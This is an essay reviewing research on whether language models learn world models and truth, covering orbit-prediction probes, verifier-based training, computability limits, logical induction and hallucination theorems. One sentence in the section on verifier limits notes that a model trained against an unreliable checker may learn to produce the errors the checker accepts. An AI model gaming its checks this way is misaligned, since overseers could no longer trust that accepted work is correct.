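Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also accounts for tides and the paths of cannonballs. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen scored above 0.9999,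 where 1 is perfect.

The researchers then trained the network further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If it had already represented masses, distances and velocities, it should have needed few examples, but its force predictions were poor. The formula the researchers fitted to these predictions was a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple comparison method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times.

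Similarly, Vafa and colleagues found that when Othello models adapted to new tasks, they tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves, as if they had learned only enough about the board to play legally. This qualifies the earlier Othello results but doesn't overturn them, because a transformer in the same study that first learned to predict moves also learned something about the board that was useful beyond that task. It correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, against 75% for a transformer without that training.

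In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa stresses that the team asked whether models had so far progressed from prediction to world models, not whether they could. There are two good reasons not to conclude from the orbit study that they can't.

One defence is that Newton's law would have added little to the network's predictions. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet followed a fixed ellipse, and a model could predict its path from the ellipse and the planet's timing alone. According to the common-cause argument, a network will learn a deeper law when the law helps with several kinds of data, and here there was only one kind. But anyone who makes this defence must accept Vafa and colleagues' point that nearly perfect prediction in one domain is poor evidence that a model has found the mechanism behind it.

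The other reason comes from Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*. The original network received coordinates as symbols rather than numbers. Each axis was divided into 7,000 intervals, each with its own symbol, and the symbols started out unrelated, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly have represented a force that depends on distance.

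They then trained networks on simplified orbits with ordinary numerical coordinates, adding noise so that small errors would not build up. When a network could see up to 100 earlier positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (0.998 on the same scale) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only two, the results reversed, and probes recovered the force at 0.999. The same kind of network learned something like Kepler's account from the longer history and something like Newton's from the shorter one.

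The Kepler-like networks also made better predictions, so training had favoured the description that predicted best, as sceptics would expect. But that description was also true, because the planets did move in ellipses. The Newton-like result is less impressive as a discovery because the researchers chose two positions knowing that Newton's law needs no more, a hint that a scientist looking for an unknown law would not have.

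### Consequences that the text leaves out

A model of the facts is of limited use if it can't be used to infer what follows from them. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built small artificial worlds in which some facts follow from others. For example, a network might see that a step left from position 2 leads to position 1, but never see a step right from position 1. If a step right always undoes a step left, that unseen step must lead back to position 2.

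Networks trained on complete paths, with every intermediate position shown, fitted the observed facts but got under 1% of such missing facts right. When the researchers hid the intermediate positions, so that the network had to work out the result of two steps at once, accuracy averaged 96% across three types of rule. When every position is shown, a network can learn each step separately, and nothing forces it to represent a position it has predicted in the same way as one it was given. Hiding the middle position forces it to use its own prediction as the starting point for the next step.

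The effect also appeared in language models. Detkov and Thomson trained four existing models on facts about renamed people, using ordinary next-token prediction. Some models read sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", while others read "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Models trained on the first wording were about 1% accurate on unseen relationships that followed from the training facts. Those trained on the second were 73% accurate for rules such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent" and 45% accurate for rules such as "predecessor is the reverse of successor". Neither wording taught the models that if Bram is Dana's parent, then Dana is Bram's child.

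This complicates both sides' arguments, because predicting text doesn't automatically teach a model to draw even simple consequences, but it can when the text leaves out steps that the reader has to supply. Human writing leaves out many such steps. In the artificial worlds, accuracy fell from 95% for facts one inference away to 49% for facts two away, though training on longer paths helped.

These tests required models to answer without writing out their working, which seems to matter a good deal. Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that no single expert in its training data could answer, because one expert knew the first fact and another knew the second. The model got 34% right when it had to answer immediately, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write down the connecting fact first, it got over 60%.

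## The case that truth comes from checking, not from text

In April 2026, WIRED reported on a thought experiment by David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, in which a language model is released among people who believe that the Earth is flat. If the model learns only from what they write, it will learn that the Earth is flat, and if they rate its answers, they will reward it for agreeing with them. More text and more raters would not help. According to the third position, what matters is whether an answer passes a test whose result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A verifier is anything outside the model that carries out such a test, like a proof checker, a program run or an experiment.

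### Measuring the flat Earth

A lot depends on what the flat-Earthers have already written down. Suppose that at noon on midsummer's day the Sun is directly overhead in one city and 7.2 degrees from overhead in another city 800 kilometres to the north. The Greek scholar Eratosthenes used measurements like these to calculate the size of the Earth. An angle of 7.2 degrees is a fiftieth of a circle, so if the Earth is a sphere and the Sun is very far away, the Earth's circumference is 50 × 800 = 40,000 kilometres. But the flat-Earthers can explain the same measurements equally well with a small Sun that hangs 800 / tan 7.2°, or about 6,300 kilometres, above a flat plain.

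Measuring a shadow in a third city, 4,000 kilometres north of the first, would show whether the Earth is a sphere or flat. If it is a sphere, the Sun there is 36 degrees from overhead, and a metre-long stick casts a 73-centimetre shadow. If it is flat, the angle is about 32 degrees and the shadow is 63 centimetres long.

If a traveller has already recorded that shadow in her diary, the evidence is in the text, and a model could in principle work out the shape of the Earth by reading. If she hasn't, the model can't get the measurement by reasoning about the corpus, and someone has to go north and measure a stick's shadow. So the thought experiment shows that the model needs an observation that separates the two theories, but not that it has to make the observation itself.

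### Learning from results

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want AI systems to make such observations for themselves. They object to a common form of post-training, which they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. They argue that this limits what a system can learn, because the system can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose "grounded" rewards instead, which measure the consequences of an action. For example, a chef who reads a cake recipe and marks it out of ten is prejudging it. Someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty provides a grounded reward, even though that report is also an opinion.

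In 2016, for example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and experts commenting on the second game were sure its 37th move was a mistake. The move later proved to be a key to AlphaGo's victory. Human raters might have given it a thumbs-down, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. But the rules of Go determine the winner whatever the commentators think, so a program that learns from results can learn to play such moves.

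DeepMind's AlphaProof used the same approach in mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to test them.

In an example similar to the flat-Earth story, Silver and Sutton write that an agent trained on the thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People had to form hypotheses and run experiments to get beyond each of these ways of thinking. Silver and Sutton argue that without testing ideas against the world, even a sophisticated agent will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

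Sutton went further in 2025 on the Dwarkesh Podcast, when he said that language models have no ground truth because they don't predict what will happen next. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that anyone can ask a model what a user is likely to say. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token and its prediction is checked against the text, so it has a ground truth, but only about what somebody wrote. A finished chatbot can predict a user's reply, but it usually learns nothing lasting from a wrong prediction because its weights no longer change.

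In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that learning by imitation can help models learn from ground truth afterwards. AlphaProof supports his argument, since it began with human proofs. Silver and Sutton themselves say that experience and human data are not exact opposites. Silver's earlier program AlphaZero learned Go without any human games, but every game of Go ends in a result that a computer can score. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that the approach will work far beyond games. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, describes it as a $5 billion startup that wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

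### Support and truth

Suppose a museum leaflet gives an opening time of ten o'clock, but the museum has since changed it to eleven. A user gives a chatbot the leaflet and asks when the museum opens. The answer "ten" would be false, even though it matches the leaflet. Another chatbot, without the leaflet, might guess "eleven" and be right without any evidence. A verifier that compared both answers with the leaflet would accept "ten" and reject "eleven".

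A claim can also be false even when the evidence supporting it contains no errors. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, a 2025 paper, points out that people form inductive expectations that later prove false, and argues that language models can't avoid this either.

Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, builds a standard for language models on this distinction. He calls a model "faithful" if its output matches its evidence, and "factual" if that evidence is also correct. To be faithful, a model must satisfy a condition that he calls evidential closure: every sentence it produces must be synonymous with a claim for which it has evidence. Two sentences are synonymous, in his sense, if they are true in exactly the same circumstances. If E is the set of sentences for which the model has evidence, together with all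 their paraphrases, the system weights each possible output by

p(sentence | corpus, prompt) × (1 if the sentence is in E, otherwise 0)

The language model makes the output fluent, and E determines what the system may assert.

A system that gets its evidence from cameras would have to learn what is in front of it, which sentences describe that, and which other sentences mean the same thing. A text-only system needs a stock of verified sentences and a way to recognise paraphrases. Bouyamourn sketches a simple procedure called Learn-Babble-Prune. The system takes an online encyclopaedia as its evidence, and a language model writes an answer. The system prints the answer if it paraphrases a sentence in the encyclopaedia, and otherwise prints "I don't know."

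If its evidence were the flat-Earthers' encyclopaedia, this system would tell users that the Earth is flat and withhold the right answer, while remaining perfectly faithful to that evidence. Evidential closure stops a model from making things up, but it can't correct a mistake in the evidence.

The condition also rules out valid deductions. Given "All birds can fly" and "Penguins are birds", the system could not conclude that penguins can fly, because the conclusion doesn't paraphrase either sentence. Bouyamourn leaves logical operators and combinations of facts to future work. He also writes that a model can make only as many true claims as its evidence entails, which suggests a looser condition that would allow such deductions. But then the system would first have to resolve any contradictions in its encyclopaedia, just as a model trained on conflicting texts must.

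Bouyamourn also proves that training on text cannot guarantee true output, even if every sentence in the corpus is true. A model trained on "Lyon is in France" and "Marseille is in France" might write "Geneva is in France." His proof compares two possible worlds with the same corpus. The model gives the same output in both because it has no information beyond the corpus, but that output is true in one world and false in the other.

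The proof is valid, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur. In most cases, if the facts had been different, the corpus would have been different too. On a flat Earth, the traveller in the third city would have written down 63 centimetres instead of 73. A similar argument shows that observation doesn't guarantee truth either, since a broken thermometer can give the same reading on a hot day and a cold one. The advantage of observation is that instruments aren't influenced by what people already believe.

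### The limits of verifiers

A checker with a low error rate can still be wrong about many of the answers it accepts. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to hard problems and ten are right. A checker that accepts every right answer and one in a hundred wrong ones will accept ten right answers and about ten wrong ones, so about half of the answers it accepts are wrong. Proof checkers rarely make such mistakes, although they can't tell whether a formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. Software tests are weaker, since a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input nobody tried. When developers use an unreliable checker as the reward in training, the model may learn to produce the errors the checker accepts.

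Experiments on physical systems also take time and money, and a mistake can damage equipment. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a panel discussion at which the physicist Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when a system can run many experiments quickly and almost for free, as in Go. Another physicist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, considered an AI that learned by trial and error to steer protons around the Large Hadron Collider, where a single mistake could melt the beam pipe. Silver agreed that the method belongs in areas where a system can learn from small mistakes.

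Using a simulator would protect the beam pipe, but the system would then learn what works in the simulator. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed think the world is massively more complex than any simulator.

Many questions in history, policy and ethics have no verifier. Historians can test some claims, for example by using tree rings to date a building when two chronicles disagree about its age. But they can't rerun the summer of 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo to see whether war still breaks out. A government can measure employment after it raises the minimum wage, but it can't observe what employment would have been without the rise. People who agree on the figures may still disagree about the policy, because some care more about wages and others more about jobs. In ethics, it is not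 even clear what an experiment would measure.

Silver and Sutton reply that many signals in the world could serve as rewards, including exam results, costs and carbon dioxide levels. For a user who wants to get fitter, a system might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mix based on the user's satisfaction. This seems workable for fitness, but someone still has to choose what to measure. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. Bouyamourn acknowledges a similar problem with his evidence sets, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as evidence in some domains. In those domains, the choice of test may itself reflect a consensus.

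### Other people's observations

Most people know about the shape of the Earth and the Moon landing only from other people's accounts, and scientists also read about far more experiments than they perform.

Silver and Sutton say that physics needed interaction with the real world to get beyond Newton, but other people made the observations that tested Einstein's theory. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's law predicted. Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity explained the difference, using figures that astronomers had already published. His theory also predicted how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. Nobody had measured this adequately, so testing it required new observations, which two expeditions made by photographing a solar eclipse in 1919.

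Text can therefore contain the results of checks, so the contrast between checking and text is less sharp than the third position suggests. Bouyamourn similarly says that encyclopaedia writers have already turned information about the world into text. But a fixed corpus can't provide the answer to a question that nobody had thought to investigate when its texts were written.

A system that can investigate for itself does not depend only on its training text. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that language models lack safeguards such as new evidence and experiments unless people add tools or oversight. Developers now commonly add tools, but how useful each one is depends on the question. Among the flat-Earthers, a web search would return more pages saying the Earth is flat. Running code could confirm that 800 / tan 7.2° is about 6,300, but not that the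 Sun is 6,300 kilometres away. A robot could find out whether it is by measuring a shadow in the third city.

Supporters of the third position agree with the sceptics that neither pretraining nor human ratings reward truth for its own sake, and that both can pass on mistakes most people share. But they reject the sceptics' strong conclusion. A proof can be valid even if a program produced it by guessing, so a model trained on text can contribute to reliable results if a good verifier tests its output.

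This argument also partly agrees with the view that prediction teaches models about the world, since Silver and Sutton want agents to build world models that predict the consequences of their actions. They doubt that human text can take an agent far enough, and they are probably right about things nobody has observed. The common-cause argument is stronger for things that many people have measured and recorded, because those records already contain much of the evidence a new experiment would provide.

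## What any computer can and cannot decide about truth

A proof checker tests a proof that someone has already found. Working out whether a proof exists is harder, and for ordinary arithmetic no program can do it for every sentence. This limit applies to language models because they are programs, and it also applies to any fixed method a person could carry out with pencil and paper. Other limits come from how developers build and train language models, and a different design may remove them.

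### Listing theorems and deciding them

An axiom system consists of starting sentences, called axioms, and rules for deriving more sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A theorem is a sentence that has a proof. The standard axiom system for the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, which has axioms for addition and multiplication and a principle of induction.

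A short program can print every theorem of Peano arithmetic. It goes through every string one symbol long, then every string two symbols long, and so on. It checks whether each string is a valid proof, and if so it prints the last line. It eventually prints every theorem, because each one has a proof of finite length.

Unlike listing theorems, deciding whether a given sentence is a theorem requires a program to stop with a yes or no answer. If the sentence is a theorem, the program can wait for it to appear on the list. If it isn't, the program will wait forever, because it can never rule out a proof longer than those it has checked. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed, in different ways, that no method can decide this for every sentence.

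Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, applies a stronger classical result to AI systems that may decline to answer. Call a sentence refutable if its negation is a theorem. Suppose that Peano arithmetic is consistent and that a program called Sorter always stops, answers "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one. For all other sentences any answer will do, including "I don't know". We can then build a second program, Contrary, which works like this:

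1. Contrary takes the text of some program p as its input.
2. It writes down the sentence "p, given its own text, prints *no*". Arithmetic can express this, because numbers can encode programs and the steps they take.
3. It runs Sorter on that sentence. If Sorter answers "yes", Contrary prints *yes*. After any other answer, Contrary prints *no*.

Now we give Contrary its own text. If it prints *no*, a record of the run proves the sentence true, so Sorter must have answered "yes" and Contrary must have printed *yes*. If it prints *yes*, the record refutes the sentence, so Sorter must have answered "no" and Contrary must have printed *no*. Either way we get a contradiction, so Sorter can't exist.

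A program that must always stop therefore can't answer every provable or refutable sentence correctly, even if it may say "I don't know" to the rest. As Imamura notes, a program that may run forever can do so by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time and reporting whichever it finds, but it will never stop if there is neither.

The theorem rules out any single method that works for every sentence, but it doesn't make any particular sentence unanswerable. A mathematician or a model can go on proving new sentences indefinitely.

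### Incompleteness, truth and the theories that escape

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem now takes only a few lines. Suppose a consistent system of this kind proved or refuted every sentence. A program could then run through the theorems until either the sentence or its negation appeared, and it would always stop. That program would be a Sorter, so the system must leave some sentences undecided. Adding one of them as a new axiom doesn't help for long, because the enlarged system has gaps of its own. (Gödel published his theorem in 1931, before Church and Turing's work, and used a sentence that in effect states its own unprovability.)

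Every sentence about the whole numbers is either true or false, so some true ones have no proof in the system. Truth in arithmetic is therefore not the same as what follows from the axioms, whichever list of axioms we choose.

Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Such a formula would let us write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it wasn't. Arithmetic does have a formula for every set that a program can list. So no program can list all the true sentences about whole numbers without also listing false ones, although a program can list all the theorems of Peano arithmetic.

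These results don't apply to some weaker theories. Mojżesz Presburger found a method for deciding every sentence about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication, and Tarski found one for the real numbers with both. For propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", a truth table is enough. In these theories, a program can work out whether any given sentence follows from the axioms.

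Even a decidable question can take more steps to answer than a language model could ever carry out. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, cite a proof that any method for deciding sentences in Presburger's theory needs at least about 2^(2^(cn)) steps on the worst sentences of length n, where c is a positive constant. If c were 0.1, a sentence of 100 symbols could take 2^1024 steps, a number with 309 digits.

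### Why probabilities don't remove the limit

Language models work with probabilities, so they may not need a Sorter. An ideal reasoner could assign probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic, 0 to every refutable sentence, and values in between to the undecided ones, all consistent with the rules of probability. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes such an assignment as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach after thinking forever.

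No program can compute such an assignment of probabilities. Suppose a program could calculate these probabilities to any precision. A theorem has probability 1, and a refutable sentence has probability 0 because its negation is a theorem. We could then ask for the probability of any sentence to within 0.1 and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise. The result would always be at least 0.9 for a theorem and at most 0.1 for a refutable sentence, so this procedure would be a Sorter again.

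Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that weakening the requirement doesn't help, for example by asking only for a program that supplies better and better lower bounds. Such a program would also supply upper bounds, because a lower bound on a sentence's negation gives an upper bound on the sentence. They do construct an assignment that a program can approach in the limit, but nothing indicates at any stage how far the program still has to go, so they consider a near miss no better for finite beings than a distant one.

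So every computable system, including any we would describe as reasoning, either gives some theorem a probability below 1 or breaks the rules of probability somewhere. The incoherence researchers measure in real models usually concerns much easier questions, where this limit does not make it unavoidable.

Turning probabilities into plain assertions raises a problem separate from computability. Suppose a fair lottery has 100 tickets and one winner, and a chatbot asserts every claim to which it assigns a probability above 0.95. It will assert of each ticket that it loses, since each of those claims has a probability of 0.99. Together the claims imply that no ticket wins, which is false. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025), in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change*, work out exactly when a threshold yields a deductively closed set of beliefs, meaning one that contains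 everything it implies. In this lottery the threshold has to be above 0.99, so the chatbot could assert only what is certain. Even a model with flawless probabilities would contradict itself if it stated every likely claim flatly, which is a good reason for it to state its confidence.

### Logical induction

Mathematicians judge how likely a conjecture is to be true long before anyone proves it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that does something similar. Each day, a slow process prints more theorems, and the algorithm updates the probabilities it assigns to sentences, including those the process hasn't reached.

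"Logical Induction" defines good probabilities through betting. The probability of a sentence is the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders are programs that choose what to buy and sell each day, and their running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, counting every scenario consistent with the theorems proved so far. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

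For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem appears on the list, each share is worth a dollar, so the trader makes 50 cents a day forever while having risked only a limited sum. An unexploitable market must therefore move the price towards $1.

Traders can also profit from prices that break the rules of probability. Suppose A and B provably can't both be true, and the market charges 40 cents for A, 30 cents for B and 60 cents for "A or B". A trader can sell A and B separately for a total of 70 cents and buy "A or B" for 60. Whether A, B or neither is true, the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 10 cents. If the mismatch persisted, the trader could repeat this every day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices settle down, and that the final prices are coherent and give every theorem a probability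 of 1.

"Logical Induction" proves that logical inductors exist by merging all the eligible traders into one firm with limits on its losses, then searching each day for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Because each strategy must change smoothly with the price, a firm that would buy at a low price and sell at a high one will do neither at some price in between.

A program can easily be right in the limit by giving every sentence probability 0 and switching to 1 when a proof appears. Logical inductors are more interesting because they can give good probabilities before a proof appears. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2 but need an enormous time to run. By day n, a logical inductor learns to give a high probability to the claim that the program's output for input n is one of these three numbers, however long the run would take. If no fast method predicts the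 digits of π, it gives "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10% for large n. The paper compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's formulas after checking enough of them.

The algorithm is compatible with the impossibility result because its probabilities on any given day are computable but not fully coherent, while the limits they approach are coherent but not computable. No program can calculate how long a theorem's probability will take to come within a given margin of 1, such as 0.01. If one could, we could decide whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the sentence's probability was still too low after the calculated time. The probability of a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below 1, so with a small enough margin one of the two searches would always succeed.

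Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It shows that a learner can start with inconsistent opinions, watch a stream of theorems and move towards a consistent view. It isn't evidence that language models do this, because nothing in their training corresponds to the algorithm's traders.

### Can a model learn truth from a list of true sentences?

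In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Can we apply formal theory analysis to the truth of LLM outputs?*, Sergia uses computability to argue that large language models can't reach consistent truth. Sergia imagines a machine that prints the true statements of a simple formal system one by one, and a learner that reads the first n statements and tries to predict the ones that follow. The learner uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. Sergia suspects that more data would only let the learner memorise more statements, because "truth does not generalize this way", but presents this as an intuition and asks for answers from people who know the theory better.

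Predicting the list turns out to be easy. Suppose the shortest program that prints it is 1,000 bits long. Solomonoff induction gives that program a starting weight of at least 2^−1000, which limits the learner's total loss over the whole infinite list to 1,000 bits. Giving the correct next symbol a probability of one half costs one bit, so the learner can give it less than that fewer than 1,000 times, however long the list runs. After that, every new theorem is one it has never seen, and it predicts nearly all of them symbol by symbol. This is generalisation by any ordinary standard, and it works even for Peano arithmetic. (The post treats the trained learner as computable, which Solomonoff induction is not. But the program that prints the list is computable, and it predicts the list perfectly.)

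Another goal in the post is a machine that can take the beginning of a true statement and complete it truthfully. If the statement is provable, a program can do this by going through the theorems until it finds one with that beginning.

Neither ability is enough to decide whether a *given* sentence is true. A perfect predictor of the list can produce the next theorem, but we may have to wait forever to find out whether a particular sentence appears. A system that chooses its own sentences can always write true ones, but a chatbot has to respond to whatever its users ask.

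The post's more technical questions concern the probability that a true formula starts with a particular symbol, such as "not". If we count formulas as the machine prints them, the answer depends on the printing order, because infinitely many true formulas start with "not" and infinitely many don't. Printing the two kinds alternately gives a share of one half for those that start with "not". Printing them in alternating blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes the share swing between about a third and two thirds forever. Sergia expected the share to go up and down, and it can, but this comes from the printing order and has nothing to do with truth. It can happen with a decidable theory too.

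To get a stable answer, we can give each formula a fixed weight, with long formulas getting little weight and all the weights adding up to 1. In a decidable theory, a program can calculate the total weight of the true formulas that start with "not" to any precision by deciding all the short ones and ignoring the rest. For the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a program can only add up the weights of the theorems it has found so far, which gives a rising lower bound but doesn't show how much is missing. If a program could calculate the exact total, it could decide whether any formula is a theorem, because once the missing weight was smaller than the weight of a formula it hadn't found, that formula could not be a theorem. *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (2017) describes a related number, the probability that a universal computer fed random bits prints a provable sentence. A program can approach that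 number from below too, but its digits are random in a strict mathematical sense.

Sergia hoped to keep the system simple by leaving out the induction axiom, but that does not make arithmetic decidable. Robinson arithmetic, a well-known fragment without induction, is still undecidable because it has both addition and multiplication. Presburger's theory keeps induction and is decidable. Undecidability is probably not an obstacle for the everyday logic in the post ("Socrates is a man, therefore...").

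The post concludes that models need feedback from real tasks, such as whether a patient recovered. That may well be right, but the reason is that the patient's recovery doesn't follow from any axioms the model has read. Even a computer that could decide whether any statement is a theorem would need the same feedback.

### One pass through the network, and many written steps

Some limits do come from the design of language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does the same number of rounds of work in a single pass whether the question has ten words or ten thousand. According to *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single pass can therefore solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve. Their proof assumes that the network stores numbers with a precision that grows only logarithmically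 with the length of the input. The shallow circuits, which belong to a class called TC0, have a fixed number of layers however long the input is, and their gates can test whether enough of their inputs are switched on. Such circuits can multiply long numbers or sort a list.

They have trouble when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and we ask where it ends up after a list of n swaps. If TC0 is smaller than a neighbouring class called NC1, as complexity theorists expect, no network with a fixed number of layers can answer this in one pass for lists of every length. A network that can write down the ball's position after each swap can solve the problem, because each step needs only the last recorded position and the next swap.

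*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) surveys how much such notes add:

| Written steps for an input of length n | What the network can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Polynomially many, such as n² | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Some of these results use simplified versions of attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look up earlier tokens. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. To imitate one, the network writes one token for each step, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Attention then finds the last symbol written at the machine's current position. The construction in *The Expressive Power of Low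 Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses much less precise numbers, but its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the running time. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* constructs networks that replace some of the written tokens with repeated passes through the same layers, which also provide more steps.

Checking a formal proof takes polynomial time, so a transformer that writes out enough steps can in principle follow any rule of inference that a proof checker uses. This answers Cheng's argument that language models can't reason correctly because of how they work, at least as a claim about the architecture. However, the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. The limits Church and Turing proved still apply with unlimited steps, because the network is then exactly as powerful as a Turing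 machine, and no Turing machine can be a Sorter.

### What the hallucination theorems prove

In most of this literature, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement. Several papers prove that language models must hallucinate, but the proofs rest on very different assumptions.

Xu and colleagues treat a language model as any program that always stops with an answer, and the truth as a function f that gives the one correct answer to each prompt. They list all the models under consideration, including each model at every stage of its training, and define f so that its answer to prompt 1 differs from model 1's, its answer to prompt 2 from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one prompt, and a small change to the construction makes each one wrong about infinitely many.

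The proof is correct, but it defines f purely to disagree with the models, which makes f a strange sort of truth. It shows that no model is right in every possible world, but not how often a model is wrong in ours. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one, but people don't ask chatbots to compute f. Their list of concrete tasks is more persuasive. One task is to print every string of zeros and ones of a given length. There are about a quadrillion such strings of length 50, so no model whose running time grows only polynomially can do this for every length.

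They exempt models that never answer an unfamiliar question, and models that get information about f from outside, such as from a database. The second exemption depends on what the tool provides. A calculator or code interpreter is also a program, so a model that uses one is still subject to the theorem, whereas a database of answers adds facts that the training examples may have lacked. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem by constructing a single standard of correctness on which every language model fails infinitely often. It also argues that such errors can be rare enough not to matter, since infinitely many prompts may still make up a tiny share of what people ask.

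Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate how often a model errs, using statistics instead of computability. They consider arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. They assume training documents that contain no falsehoods and at most one such fact each, and a model that writes without a prompt. The model is calibrated, in their sense, if claims that it produces with a certain frequency turn up equally often, on average, in real text. They also assume that no unseen fact is much more likely than the rest. In the simplest version, with at least 99% probability:

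hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of documents. The first term comes from an old statistical rule. If half the lunches in a large sample appear only once, then about half of the next lunches will be new. A calibrated model must therefore put about half its probability on lunches it hasn't read about, and it can't tell the real ones from the far more numerous imaginary ones. With a million documents, perfect calibration and a billion possible falsehoods for every fact, the bound is 0.5 − 0.0000003 − 0.007, or about 49%.

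Kalai and Vempala say that their result doesn't make hallucination inevitable. It gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in facts that many documents repeat. A developer can also give up calibration to reduce hallucination. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested this by making a model overconfident about facts it had learned well, and the model hallucinated less.

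Kalai and colleagues later extended the argument to all kinds of errors by comparing writing with a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors in an even mixture of the two. Any base model can do this task after a fashion: we count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

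where δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take birthdays, with one right date and 364 wrong ones for each person. If the model can do no better than a coin toss at telling them apart, the misclassification rate is a half, and a calibrated model has an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This is about what we would expect from someone guessing strangers' birthdays. A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is a terrible predictor of text, and this shows up as a large δ.

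Developers could train finished chatbots to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that chatbots still guess because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If wrong answers lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, so this part of the problem comes from incentives that people could change.

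In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) models how a network combines information it already has, treating its components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and trying to influence the answer. Ideally, the components would report what they know truthfully, every relevant one would take part, the answer would be the best their knowledge allows, and the result would carry no more confidence than they supplied. He proves that no mechanism can guarantee all four conditions when the components compete over a fact they all hold, although the four no longer conflict without such competition.

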